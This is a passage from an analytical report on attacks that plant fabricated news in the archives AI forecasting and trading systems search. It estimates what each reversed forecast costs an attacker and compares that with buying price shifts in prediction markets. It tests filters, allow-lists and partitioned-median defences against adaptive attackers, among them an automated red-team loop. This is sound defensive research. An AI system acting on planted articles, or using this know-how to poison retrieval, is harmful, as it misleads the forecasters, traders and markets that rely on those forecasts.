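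The last term can outweigh all the others. A 2% chance of losing $50,000 adds $1,000 to the expected cost of an attack, even if the articles cost almost nothing. In May 2015, someone filed a false offer to buy the cosmetics company Avon on EDGAR, the public filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Avon's shares rose 20%, according to an SEC press release that Zhang and Stadie cite. Three weeks later, the SEC announced that it had frozen the profits from the scheme.

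The false Walmart release of 2021 also needed only one document. An earlier hoax had a much larger effect. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes, as Wang and Saxena recount in *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026).

These cases show that one cheap fabrication can move a large market, but not what an average attempt would achieve, because nobody counts the false press releases that had no effect. The 2013 hoax also depended on breaking into a trusted account, which the attacker in the two forecasting studies cannot do.

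### Cost per additional reversal

Some forecasts would have reversed without the attack, so dividing the spending by all reversals makes an attack look too cheap. A better measure is

cost per additional reversal = spending / (reversal rate − control rate).

These estimates assume that every article reaches the archive, and they leave out fixed costs and penalties. In Lu and Zhang's basic Qwen system, one planted article reversed 56% of the forecasts that opposed it, while a re-run without any article moved 12% of forecasts across 0.5. If an article costs *c*, each additional reversal therefore costs *c* / (0.56 − 0.12), or about 2.3*c*. Five articles reversed 74%, compared with 30% for five placebo articles, so each additional reversal costs 5*c* / (0.74 − 0.30), or about 11.4*c*. At $100 per article, these are about $230 and $1,140.

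The one-article and five-article estimates use different controls because Lu and Zhang ran the placebo only with five articles. Using the 12% re-run rate for both gives costs per additional reversal of 2.3*c* for one article and 8.1*c* for five. Using the 30% placebo rate for both gives 3.8*c* and 11.4*c*. One article is much cheaper either way. Sampling error matters less than the choice of control. The 95% interval for the five-article reversal rate is 68% to 79%, so the cost is between about 10*c* and 13*c* if the placebo rate is exact.

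The next table uses the 12% re-run rate throughout. Its last column shows the price of the articles added since the previous row, divided by the number of extra reversals they produced.

| Planted articles | Cost per additional reversal | Cost per reversal gained from the extra articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3*c* | – |
| 3 | 5.2*c* | 14*c* |
| 5 | 8.1*c* | 50*c* |
| 10 | 13.0*c* | 33*c* |

The sixth to tenth articles were probably not really better value than the fourth and fifth. The reversal rate rose by only four points between three and five articles, so a small error in either rate would change the 50*c* figure a lot. But the extra articles clearly cost several times more per reversal than the first.

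How an attacker would use ten articles therefore depends on the goal. Placing one article on each of ten questions would produce about 4.4 additional reversals among forecasts that opposed the attacker. Placing all ten on one question would produce at most one reversal, with a probability of 77% above the re-run rate. An attacker who wants to distort a benchmark or trade in many small markets would spread the articles out, while one who cares about a single election would have to accept a higher cost per reversal.

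### When some articles never reach the archive

If a crawler collects only half of the articles in time, the cost per additional reversal doubles from 2.3*c* to 4.5*c* for one article and from 11.4*c* to 22.7*c* for five. The five-article cost also doubles if the attacker puts all five on one website that the crawler collects in full half the time and otherwise misses, because the attacker pays for five articles every time but half the time none are collected.

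The loss is smaller if the five articles are on different sites and each independently has a 50% chance of arriving. At least one then arrives 97% of the time. Interpolating between Lu and Zhang's reversal rates gives an overall rate of about 65%, so the cost measured against the re-run rate rises only from 8.1*c* to about 9.4*c*. The first article to arrive has most of the effect, and the others mainly make it more likely that at least one arrives. To convert articles into money, a tester therefore needs to know whether a crawler misses single pages or whole sites, as well as how often.

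### The price for stronger systems

Zhang and Stadie's natural-retrieval tests allow the same calculation for newer models. The table gives the cost per additional reversal when the archive contains one planted article. The control rates are the simple forecaster's noise floors, 20% for stocks and 5% for yes/no questions.

| System | Stocks | Sports | Politics | Economic releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
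| Simple forecaster | 7.7*c* | 9.1*c* | 3.8*c* | 4.0*c* |
| Rebuilt AIA system | 7.7*c* | 5.9*c* | 1.7*c* | 2.4*c* |
| Rebuilt Grok system | 4.8*c* | 4.8*c* | 1.4*c* | 1.9*c* |

On political questions, the systems with several agents cost less than half as much to attack as the simple forecaster, because they nearly always find the planted article. They also cost less to attack than Lu and Zhang's small model, although that comparison is rough because the questions and archives differ.

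The cost estimates on stocks for the AIA and Grok systems are probably too high. Both systems combine many forecasts, which reduces random reversals, so a control rate taken from a single forecast subtracts too much. When Zhang and Stadie re-ran a simpler system that takes the median of eight forecasts, only 9% of opposed forecasts reversed. Using 9% as the control rate lowers the cost to 4.2*c* for AIA and 3.1*c* for Grok.

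The measure becomes unreliable when an attack's reversal rate is only slightly above the control rate. In Zhang and Stadie's test of different angles on 44 stock questions, one article reversed 26.2% of opposed forecasts, which gives a cost of about 16*c* per additional reversal. But the 95% interval, 12% to 42%, includes the 20% control rate, so the article may have had no effect and the true cost may have no upper limit. Four articles on different angles cost about 19*c* per additional reversal, and four near-copies cost more than 80*c*. These figures fit the finding that near-copies add little, but a report should give the reversal rates and their intervals as well as the cost.

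### Money lost and money moved

Research on automated trading often measures the effect of an attack by how much money the victim loses. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (2026), Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov tested a trading system that combines a statistical price forecast with a language model's reading of the news. They altered headlines on one day in a 14-month period. Some changes replaced letters with identical-looking characters so that the model misidentified the company, and others added text invisible to people. The attack reduced annual returns by up to 17.7 percentage points, or $177,000 a year on a $1 million portfolio.

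That is the worst result they found, not the average, and it measures the victim's loss, not the attacker's cost. The attacker might gain much less than the victim loses. This attacker also needs to alter the headlines the system reads, while the attacker in the forecasting studies can only publish new articles. Converting the percentage loss into a cost per reversal would require knowing what that access costs.

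Wang and Saxena's attacker is closer to the one in the forecasting studies, because it can only post on public channels. Wang and Saxena tested a trading agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, with 15 US stocks. The agent had $20,000 to spend and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. A fabricated item led it to commit about $16,000 to the trade the attacker wanted.

In one set of tests, the false items imitated events such as a takeover rumour or a regulator's decision. They changed the agent's decision in the intended direction in 474 of 990 runs (48%). The decision never changed in 150 runs without a false item, so there is no control rate to subtract, and each changed decision costs about 2.1*c*. Here *c* could be very small, because the item is a short post.

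The cost of changing a decision depended heavily on the stock targeted. In a second set of tests, which counted any change in the decision as a success, fabricated items succeeded 34% of the time for Microsoft and 87% for Amazon. Each change therefore cost about 3.0*c* for Microsoft and 1.1*c* for Amazon. An attacker who can choose among stocks pays less than the average suggests, and the same is probably true for one who can choose among forecasting questions.

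Wang and Saxena inserted each item directly into the text the agent reads, so these costs don't account for the chance that the agent never sees the post. The $16,000 is also the amount invested, not the amount lost. But one post can affect every agent that reads the same feed. If 1,000 similar accounts responded the same way, the post would lead to $16 million of orders at the same cost to the attacker. The cost per reversal also falls when several forecasting systems search the same archive.

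### When an attack pays

Ignoring the risk of being caught, an attack breaks even when a reversal is worth as much to the attacker as the cost per additional reversal. If that cost is 2.3*c* and an article costs *c* = $20, the attack is profitable only if a reversal is worth more than about $45.

Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, makes a similar comparison for two sellers who can manipulate an AI search engine. Without an attack, they share the market equally. If one attacks and succeeds, it takes the whole market. As a share of the total profit available, the attacker's gain from a single attack is

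success probability / 2 − cost.

Hu then takes success rates and costs from earlier experiments. Attacks through outside web pages succeeded at most about 25% of the time, while more direct manipulation succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials in some settings. One group spent about $15, $50 and $450 running the models in its experiments. Hu divides these sums by an assumed profit of $1,000 to $100,000, so the cost comes to between 0.015% and 45% of the profit.

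With a 25% success probability, an attack pays if it costs less than 12.5% of the profit. A $15 attack pays only if the profit exceeds $120, and a $450 attack only if it exceeds $3,600. The calculation leaves out retaliation by the other seller, which is the main subject of Hu's paper.

Both inputs are rough. The dollar figures are computing costs, so they include nothing for publishing a page or for the risk of a penalty. For some experiments, Hu had no success rate and estimated one from the average rank *r* that the promoted product reached in a list of *K* items:

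(*K* − *r*) / (*K* − 1).

The formula measures how far a product rose. Treating the result as the probability of winning the whole market overstates success, since a product that always came second out of ten would score 89%. Reversal rates have a clearer meaning because the forecast either changed sides or did not.

Hu also finds that making attacks less likely to succeed does not always deter them, because weak attempts may cost almost nothing. The same applies to forecasts. If a defence cut one article's effect on the reversal rate from 44 to 4.4 percentage points, the expected cost of each additional reversal would rise from 2.3*c* to 23*c*. At $2 per article, that is only about $45.

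### Buying the same shift in a prediction market

Someone who wants to change a published probability could also buy contracts in a prediction market. Some markets use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises the price as people buy. Under the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, moving the price up from *p* to *q* costs

*b* × ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)),

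where *b* is a sum of money that determines how hard the price is to move. With *b* = $1,000, moving the price from 0.15 to 0.35 costs 1,000 × ln(0.85 / 0.65), or about $268.

However, the $268 buys about 1,116 contracts, each of which pays $1 if the event happens. If the true probability is 0.15, the contracts are worth about $167 on average, so the expected loss is only about $101. The buyer still needs the full $268 at the start and loses all of it if the event doesn't happen.

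On the fitted curve, three to four articles shift the forecast of Lu and Zhang's basic Qwen system by an average of 0.20. After the placebo correction, the same shift takes about six. Planting four articles would be cheaper than the expected trading loss if each cost less than about $25. For six articles, the limit would be about $17. These limits depend on the choice of *b* and would be ten times higher with *b* = $10,000. The articles also produce the 0.20 shift only on average across many questions, while the purchase moves this price to exactly 0.35.

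The comparison is therefore mainly useful for expressing how well a forecast resists manipulation. If a tester knows what an article costs, the formula gives the value of *b* at which a market would cost the same to move. A forecasting system that costs $100 to shift from 0.15 to 0.35 is about as well protected as a market with *b* = $1,000, judged by expected loss before anyone else trades.

Small real markets can be even cheaper to move. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a platform that uses its own currency, Mana. The researchers randomly chose whether to raise each market's price by five percentage points, lower it by five, or leave it alone. They excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 Mana to move, or about $2 at the price Manifold then charged for Mana.

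Most of these markets use a different formula, under which the market maker keeps the product of its "yes" and "no" contracts constant. If it holds *n* "no" contracts, raising the price costs

*n* × (√(odds after / odds before) − 1).

With 1,000 contracts of each kind, moving the price from 50% to 55% costs about 106 Mana, or $1.06. Because of the $2 limit, the experiment can't show what it costs to move a busy market. The average market in the sample had only 27 traders at the time.

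Other traders partly reversed the price changes, most quickly in the first week, but an effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more activity or a matching question on another platform were harder to manipulate. Rasooly and Rozzi found broadly similar results in a follow-up using a currency that users could exchange for dollars.

Their model suggests why prices may not recover fully. In a simulated market with 11 traders, only about 40% of a five-point push disappeared. When traders changed their beliefs to match the market price, none of it disappeared. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) used simulated election markets and found that a wealthy trader can temporarily shift the price in proportion to their share of the money in the market. The shift is larger and lasts longer when other traders follow the crowd and learn slowly.

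A trader who thinks a market price is too high can profit by selling, so a manipulator who wants to keep it high has to keep buying. Nobody profits as directly from correcting an AI forecast that planted articles have shifted. Lu and Zhang's system searches 60 days of news, so one article can affect every forecast on a question for up to two months at no further cost, unless a denial or newer reporting outweighs it.

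A planted article may also move the market at other people's expense. A fund that trades on an AI forecast raised by the article buys the contracts and loses money if the event does not happen. An attacker who already holds those contracts could sell them at the higher price.

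## How defences and adaptive attackers change the result

Defences against planted articles make the attack harder, either by making each article less likely to reach the model or by forcing the attacker to get more of them through. Several simple defences reduced reversals almost to the noise floor when the researchers had written the articles without a defence in mind, but they did much less against articles adapted to the defence.

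### Restricting the publishers

An allow-list names the publishers whose articles the system may read, and software outside the model drops everything else. Lu and Zhang allowed only the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in their archive, out of 10,600. With this list in place, five articles from unknown websites reversed 14% of opposed forecasts in the basic Qwen system, compared with 74% without it. When the same articles carried the names of listed publishers, they reversed 77%.

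Each reversal beyond the 12% re-run rate costs the attacker 8.1*c* without the list and 7.7*c* when the attacker can borrow a listed name. For articles from unknown websites, the cost has no clear upper limit because their 14% reversal rate is barely above the re-run rate. The list's value therefore depends entirely on how the system establishes who published an article. Lu and Zhang conclude that the system needs proof of origin, such as a verified web domain or a signed news feed, because the attacker controls the publisher label in a crawled archive.

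A verified list would still admit some planted articles. Zhang and Stadie did not test a list, but they point out that it would let through the paid press-release wires their attacker can use. The fabricated polls of August 2026 spread through real news organisations, which a list would probably include. In such cases the list changes what an attacker pays to place an article but doesn't stop the attack.

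### Removing passages judged fabricated

Zhang and Stadie's filter has the forecasting model itself check each of the five retrieved passages for fabrication. The model reads each passage separately, with only the date as context. The system drops the passages it flags and forecasts from the rest. In 5% of cases no passages remain, and the model forecasts from the question alone.

When the article was forced into the context on 100 stock questions, the filter cut the reversal rate from 74% to 23%, close to the simple forecaster's noise floor of 20%. On stock questions from ForecastBench, the rate fell from 67% to 17%.

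The filter removed 99.7% of the planted articles, but this doesn't mean the models can recognise a fabrication. In a separate verification test, Zhang and Stadie showed four models 975 passages one at a time, a fifth of them planted.

| Model | Planted passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
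| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |
| All four | 98% | 46% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a passage is fabricated by 0.98 / 0.46, or about 2.1. If one passage in a hundred were planted, about 98% of the flagged passages would be genuine.

The models do so badly because the events happened after their training. They have nothing to check a report against, so a real fine announced this morning looks much like an invented one. They can detect some difference, since they picked out the fabricated passage 94% of the time when told that exactly one of five was fabricated, but no working system gets that hint.

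The wording of the check also matters. One of Zhang and Stadie's five simple forecasters drops passages it classifies as incorrect, but a forced article still reversed 84% of its opposed forecasts, about the same as in the other four.

Lu and Zhang tried a filter that discards much less real news. It measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Articles written by a language model tend to have low perplexity. A threshold that rejected 5% of genuine articles removed every planted one, but a small model had written the planted articles. When Zhang and Stadie ran a different detector of machine-written text on their yes/no articles, 226 of 230 scored within the range of genuine news, so this kind of filter may not catch articles from a better writer.

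### Why a median resists one article

For partitioned retrieval, Zhang and Stadie divided the archive into eight parts with no passage in common. Each of eight runs searches only its own part, so an article in one part can reach only one run. The system reports the median of the eight forecasts. This defence doesn't require the system to recognise a fabrication.

Suppose the eight clean forecasts are 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.16, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.25. The median is the midpoint of the fourth and fifth, 0.155. If a planted article changes the 0.10 forecast to 0.99, the median rises only to 0.17, while the mean rises from 0.16 to 0.27.

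All eight forecasts start below 0.5. After an attacker changes three of them, five are still below 0.5, so both middle values are too and the median can't cross. After four changes, the fifth value belongs to the attacker and may pull the midpoint over. In general, if *b* of the eight clean forecasts are below 0.5, the median stays there through any

*b* − 5

changes. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, proved the matching result for an odd number *T* of values, where the limit is *b* − (*T* + 1) / 2. They were protecting models from corrupted training data, but the arithmetic is the same.

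The formula also shows that a median protects a clear forecast well but does little to protect a close one. If only five of the eight clean forecasts are below 0.5, the limit is zero and a single article may be enough.

In Zhang and Stadie's test on stocks, the reversal rate was 82% when all eight runs read the article and 14% when partitioning limited it to one run. Partitioning helped much less when the system had to find the article itself. On one set of stock questions, one article reversed 20% of opposed forecasts in the ordinary eight-run system and 15% in the partitioned one. The larger reduction applies to systems that nearly always find the article.

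Lu and Zhang divided the search results instead of the archive. Their system makes one forecast from each article it keeps and one without any article, then takes the median. The table compares its results with those of the undefended basic Qwen system, again using the 12% re-run rate as the control.

| Planted articles | Reversal rate, undefended | Reversal rate, defended | Cost per additional reversal, undefended | Cost per additional reversal, defended |
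|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 18% | 2.3*c* | 17*c* |
| 5 | 74% | 52% | 8.1*c* | 12.5*c* |

With the defence in place, five articles cost less per reversal than one, which was previously the best value, because five often supply most of the roughly seven forecasts behind each median. The cost of the cheapest attack in the table rises about fivefold, from 2.3*c* to 12.5*c*. The 17*c* figure is uncertain because Lu and Zhang regard the 18% as no different from noise.

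### Which defences need control of the archive

Zhang and Stadie tested two defences, filtering and partitioning. A filter can screen whatever a search engine returns, but partitioning requires control of the archive, because a system that searches the open web cannot divide it into eight parts. The AIA and Grok systems could therefore use only the filter. An allow-list can also screen search results if the system can verify each source.

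Dividing the search results, as Lu and Zhang did, avoids this problem for a system that searches once. Dividing them is harder when ten agents each run their own searches, since several may find the same article. The system would have to assign each source to one agent and hide it from the others. Zhang and Stadie mention isolating sources this way but did not test it.

### What a formal guarantee covers

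Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, developed the defence on which Zhang and Stadie based partitioned retrieval. In its simplest form, the model answers a multiple-choice question once from each retrieved passage, and the most common answer wins. An attacker who can add *k* passages to the results can't change the winning answer if it leads by more than *k* votes among the genuine passages that remain. This holds whatever the planted passages contain and however much the attacker knows about the system.

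This guarantee applies to individual questions, and many don't qualify. On the question-answering dataset RealtimeQA, the defended system answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, but Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer under attack for only 38%. They mainly tested small attacks, such as one planted passage among ten.

The guarantee assumes a given number of planted passages in the search results, so it doesn't show how many articles an attacker must publish to get them there. It also doesn't make a forecast accurate. If real but misleading news has influenced all eight runs, their median will be wrong even though it is very stable.

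A guarantee for partitioned forecasts would also require all passages from one article to be in the same part, because a long article could otherwise appear in several runs. The runs would have to be repeatable too, but Zhang and Stadie's include some randomness. They calculated no guarantee, so their 14% is only a measurement.

The guarantee in *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) depends on more assumptions. The system gets an answer from each document separately, uses a second model to find pairs of answers that contradict each other, and keeps the largest group of documents whose answers don't conflict. It breaks ties in favour of documents that rank higher in the search. The chance of keeping a planted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, if at most a fifth are planted and the second model rarely errs.

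Both conditions could easily fail in forecasting. In Lu and Zhang's five-article test, planted articles made up about two fifths of what the basic system kept. Contradictions are also harder to define for probabilities. Two answers that name different mountains as the highest clearly conflict, but forecasts of 0.3 and 0.6 may just reflect different evidence.

### The price on days without an attack

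Most forecasts will involve no planted article, so a defence's effect on ordinary forecasts matters a lot. Zhang and Stadie compared decisions with and without each defence when nobody had planted anything. The last column gives the rate for simply re-running the undefended system.

| Defence | Clean decisions changed | Plain re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 27% | 18% |
| Partitioned retrieval | 21% | 9% |
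| Both | 29% | 9% |

Together, the two defences change about 20 percentage points more decisions than chance does. Many forecasts become too small to act on, so the share with no call rises from 62% to 76%. The filter discards 39% of the genuine passages it reads. Each forecast takes 48 model calls (40 for filtering and eight for forecasting), compared with one for the simple forecaster.

The defences do much of their damage to new information, which is what a forecasting system searches for. Used on its own, the filter removed 47% of the genuine articles that Zhang and Stadie used as controls. Partitioning cut the response to these articles by about a third, because a true story reported in only one passage reaches only one run, and taking the median reduces its influence just as it would a fabrication's.

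Lu and Zhang found almost no loss of accuracy from these defences. The allow-list left the basic system's Brier score at about 0.25, and forecasting from one article at a time improved it to 0.222. But search was already making this system's forecasts worse, so limiting the influence of news could hardly have hurt them. The same defences could reduce accuracy more in a system that benefits from search.

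### When the attacker adapts

The 23% and 14% reversal rates apply to attackers who don't know about the defence. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that defences designed around known attacks offer no guarantee, and that attackers can often get past them with little effort. In both forecasting studies, the researchers recovered part of the attack's effect by adapting it to the defence.

Zhang and Stadie's adapted articles reversed 32% of opposed forecasts with or without the filter. An ordinary planted article reversed 74% without it. The filter therefore still reduced the attack's effect by more than half, because articles that could pass it were less persuasive. Adapting weakened the attack less in Lu and Zhang's study, where five articles adapted to the perplexity filter still reversed 67%.

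Partitioning alone failed against more planted articles. Its reversal rate rose from 15% with one article to 38% with four, no better than the 33% in the ordinary eight-run system on the same questions.

Zhang and Stadie then combined the defences by having each of the eight runs filter its own passages. Four ordinary planted articles reversed 11% of opposed forecasts, close to the 9% expected from a re-run. The next table gives the results for articles adapted to the filter.

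| Adapted articles | Runs that read one after filtering | Reversal rate, partitioning alone | Reversal rate, both defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 | 15% | 17% | 7% |
| 8 | 24% | 19% | 14% |
| 16 | 38% | 26% | 18% |

The combination held at four articles and weakened at sixteen. Zhang and Stadie had decided beforehand to call it beaten if the reversal rate rose by at least ten points from the four-article level and the 95% interval for the rise excluded zero. At sixteen articles the rate rose by 11 points, with an interval of 2 to 20, which met both conditions.

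The word "beaten" is too strong for this evidence. The test covered 42 questions, and the interval around the 18% runs from 8% to 29%, which includes the 9% re-run rate. The share of all decisions that changed, 17%, was more clearly above the 9% re-run rate.

Even if the 18% is exact, reversing a forecast with sixteen articles is expensive. Each additional reversal costs 16*c* / (0.18 − 0.09), or about 180*c*, compared with about 9*c* when using one ordinary article against the undefended eight-run system. These are rough estimates from different questions, but they suggest that the combined defence raises the cost about twentyfold, from $180 to $3,600 at $20 per article.

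### An attacker that learns from its results

Adapting an attack by hand takes time, but software can do some of the work. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated loop for testing trading agents. A language model writes misleading versions of real news. Two checks reject versions that stray too far from the original or look too obviously false, and the rest go into the agent's news store. The loop then compares the agent's decision with its decision on clean news, records which kinds of change altered it, and uses those more often in the next round.

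Liu and colleagues report two metrics. The misinformation exposure rate is the share of retrieved items that are planted:

planted items retrieved / all items retrieved.

In the forecasting tests, exposure is instead a share of runs. The attack success rate is the share of decisions that differ from the clean ones in either direction.

Over 60 days of Bitcoin trading, the exposure rate was 69% and the success rate 26.7%, or 16 changed decisions. A simpler method of writing false news had a higher exposure rate, 73%, but changed only nine decisions, so getting articles retrieved was not enough. Without feedback from earlier rounds, the loop changed 13 decisions, and a difference of three out of 60 could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues do not report a clean re-run, so some of the 16 changes may be noise.

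Unlike someone who can only publish articles, this attacker sees the agent's decisions, and one component of its attack alters the agent's instructions. Without that component, the attack changed 14 decisions.

Liu and colleagues also gave the agent a summary of recent price movements and what followed similar movements in the past, which reduced the number of changed decisions from 16 to 11. The summary may not help much with forecasts, since Zhang and Stadie's stock forecasters already received a snapshot of market data and still followed most planted articles.

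### Upper and lower bounds on the attacker's cost

If a tester reverses a forecast with twelve articles, twelve is an upper bound on the minimum number needed, since a more skilful attacker might manage with three. A failed test gives no bound, because different articles might have worked. Xiang and colleagues make the same point about defences, which look stronger than they are when tested with a weak attack.

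A formal guarantee gives a lower bound on the number of articles an attacker needs because it covers every possible article. Suppose all eight clean forecasts in the partitioned system are below 0.5, its runs are repeatable, and each article stays in one part. Three articles can't move the median across 0.5, so any attacker needs at least four. If a test attack succeeds with twelve, the true minimum is between four and twelve articles, or $80 to $240 at $20 each. A better attack or a stronger guarantee would narrow that range.

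A reversal rate gives a looser bound than a single success because it is an average with sampling error. The costs per additional reversal in this section and the previous one are estimated upper bounds for the systems and questions tested. Neither forecasting study calculated a lower bound, so there is no proven minimum an attacker would have to spend.

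## Why accuracy scores do not reveal manipulation

People judge forecasting systems by their accuracy, but a successful attack can leave accuracy almost unchanged. On stock questions, Zhang and Stadie found that planted articles reversed most of the forecasts that opposed them. The share of correct forecasts barely changed, because the articles happened to favor the correct outcome about half the time.

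### The same accuracy from different forecasts

For the simple forecasters in the forced test, Zhang and Stadie counted a stock forecast as correct if it had the same sign as the actual return. They then split the questions by whether the planted article's direction matched that return. Every planted article described an invented event, so its direction could be right only by luck, for example if a share fell for some other reason in the days after a made-up fine.

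| Questions | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Main set, 183 questions* | 48% | 52% | +4 (−3 to 12) |
| Article wrong (87) | 50% | 15% | −36 (−43 to −28) |
| Article right (96) | 46% | 86% | +40 (33 to 48) |
| *ForecastBench, 74 questions* | 55% | 56% | +2 (−8 to 11) |
| Article wrong (38) | 51% | 27% | −25 (−33 to −17) |
| Article right (36) | 59% | 88% | +29 (18 to 41) |

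The ForecastBench questions cover 37 shares, each at 7 and 30 days. The pattern is the same, though accuracy fell less when the article was wrong. This is probably partly because articles reversed fewer of the 30-day forecasts.

The 86% and 15% accuracy scores in the main set follow almost directly from how often the attacked forecasts agreed with the article. Of the 2,745 clean forecasts, 1,440 disagreed with it, and 82% of those reversed under attack. About 90% of the others still agreed with it. Overall, about 86% of the attacked forecasts agreed with the article, so about 86% are correct when the article is right and only about 14% when it is wrong. The system's own forecasting skill hardly affects these scores.

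### The attacker's hit rate

Let *h* be the attacker's hit rate, the share of attacked questions on which the attacker's direction comes true. Then

attacked accuracy = *h* × 86% + (1 − *h*) × 15%.

In the main set, *h* was 96 / 183, or 52%, which gives the observed accuracy of 52%. Other attackers would have other hit rates:

| Hit rate | Attacked accuracy | A possible attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.5% | Someone with no idea which way the share will move |
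| 0.3 | 36.3% | Someone who pushes forecasts towards the less likely outcome |
| 0 | 15% | An insider who promotes only outcomes they know to be false |

The attack lowers accuracy only if the hit rate is below about 46%. An attacker who guesses therefore does not lower average accuracy, while the insider would cause an obvious collapse by attacking enough questions. Zhang and Stadie point out that anyone who trades on the attacked forecasts is in effect making the attacker's bets. Such a trader would be right about as often as before if the attacker is guessing, but would lose most of the time if the attacker is the insider.

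The result also depends on the clean forecasts being no better than coin flips. At 48% accuracy, the system had no skill to lose, so the attacker's guesses replaced its own. If a system that was right 65% of the time followed planted articles as often as this one did, a guessing attacker would reduce its accuracy to about 50%. A few hundred questions would be enough to detect that drop.

Accuracy would probably fall on the yes/no questions too. Zhang and Stadie don't split these results by outcome, but we can estimate the effect roughly. The attacker usually took the side opposite the market price, so suppose that side proved correct 30% of the time. Two thirds of the clean forecasts opposed the attacker, so clean accuracy would be about 57% even if the system knew only which side traders favoured. About 81% of the attacked forecasts favoured the attacker's side, so attacked accuracy would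 be 0.3 × 81% + 0.7 × 19%, or about 38%. The finding that average accuracy doesn't change is therefore well supported for short-term share prices, but it may not hold for questions that a system can forecast.

### When an attack improves the Brier score

Counting how many forecasts get the direction right ignores how confident each forecast is. Paleka and colleagues recommend using these counts only as a sanity check, because this kind of scoring doesn't reward a forecaster for giving honest probabilities. The Brier score does, and an attack affects it differently.

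Suppose an event has a true probability *q*, and planted articles raise the forecast from *p* to *p* + *s*. The expected Brier score changes by

*s*² + 2*s*(*p* − *q*).

If the clean forecast was exactly right, the second term is zero and the attack worsens the score by *s*² on average, or 0.04 for a shift of 0.2, even if the attacker is only guessing. But an upward attack improves the score if the clean forecast was too low by more than half the shift. The same is true of a downward attack on a forecast that was too high by that much.

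Lu and Zhang's basic Qwen system forecast too high, with clean forecasts averaging 0.49 although only 15% of the events happened. Five articles pushing each forecast down improved the system's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.217, while five pushing up worsened it to 0.451. Given the average shifts, the formula predicts 0.193 and 0.442. It correctly predicts that the score improves in the first case and worsens in the second, but it overstates the improvement, probably because the articles moved some forecasts much more than others.

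The downward articles reversed 62% of the forecasts that opposed them, including some correct ones. For example, they cut the forecast that Denis Villeneuve's next film would be related to *Dune* from 0.95 to 0.15. The film was related to *Dune*, so the squared error rose from 0.0025 to 0.7225. Someone who saw only the scores of 0.250 and 0.217 would still conclude that the system had improved.

A better system's score would improve less under this kind of attack. The cautious version of Qwen had a lower average clean forecast, 0.39, and its score improved only from 0.184 to 0.177. However, questions also tend to resolve no outside this study. Metaculus reports that 67% of the yes/no questions in its spring 2026 bot tournament resolved no, as do about 70% on its main site. An attacker who always pushed forecasts down would move them toward the correct outcome about two times in three, though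 this would improve the Brier score only where the system's forecasts were too high.

Economists have also found that manipulation need not make prediction markets less accurate, because other traders can correct for it. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), traders in laboratory markets anticipated a manipulator's biased orders and discounted them. In theory, a manipulator can even make prices more accurate, because informed traders earn more by betting against the manipulator. Zhang and Stadie's tests involve no such correction, and average accuracy holds up only because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

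Profit can be just as misleading. In Liu and colleagues' 60-day Bitcoin test, the trading agent earned 23.5% when it read only real news. Four methods of writing false news changed between 15% and 27% of its decisions. The agent earned 40%, 44% and 53% with three of them, and 22% with the fourth, which changed the most decisions. The test covered one asset over two months, so a few lucky trades could explain these returns. Still, the profits would have given the agent's owner no reason to suspect an attack.

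### Too few questions to notice

Most attackers would care about a few questions rather than a whole benchmark. In the Tether example, five articles raised the squared error from 0.0225 to 0.9025. Averaged over 300 questions, that increase worsens the Brier score by only about 0.003. Bastani and colleagues estimated that superforecasters' lead of 0.017 over the best language models was equivalent to about a year of progress. About six attacks as successful as the Tether one would worsen a system's score by the same amount. This comparison is rough because ForecastBench adjusts its scores for question difficulty.

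Ordinary variation in scores would easily hide the effect of one or two such attacks. The Metaculus tournament's 297 questions were too few to separate its top ten bots. Their average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9 on a scale that compares each bot with the others, and the 95% intervals were about 8.5 points wide. The Forecasting Research Institute also cautions that the intervals for many leading systems on ForecastBench overlap substantially.

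Zhang and Stadie report an interval of −3 to +12 points for the change in accuracy. Narrowing its width from 15 points to four would take about 2,600 independent questions instead of 183. Their questions also come from only four dates, and share prices often rise and fall together, so the attacker's 52% hit rate depended partly on what the market did in those weeks.

Paleka and colleagues describe a related problem with elections. A forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain will do very well or very badly on every question that depends on the result. A planted story could lead a system to make the same bet, and the system would rise in the rankings if the story happened to favor the winner. Testing over several separate periods, as they recommend, would make a system less likely to keep a high rank through such luck.

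Individual errors don't reveal manipulation either, because a confident mistake could come from a fabricated article or from real news that suggested the wrong outcome. Lu and Zhang's basic system was badly wrong on some questions even when nobody had planted articles, for example after real reports of an apology letter from Volodymyr Zelensky to Donald Trump.

Splitting accuracy by whether the planted article was right or wrong can show a defence's effect even when average accuracy does not. On the ForecastBench stock questions, the attack lowered accuracy by 25 points when the article was wrong. The passage filter eliminated that loss, leaving a change of +4 points (interval −4 to 11). Overall accuracy would have shown almost none of this improvement, because the attack had barely changed it.

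Average accuracy is no better at showing a defence's drawbacks. Zhang and Stadie found that clean accuracy with either the filter or partitioned retrieval was within six points of the undefended system's, a difference they could not distinguish from chance. But the filter discarded about a third of the real passages.

### A more accurate system can be easier to move

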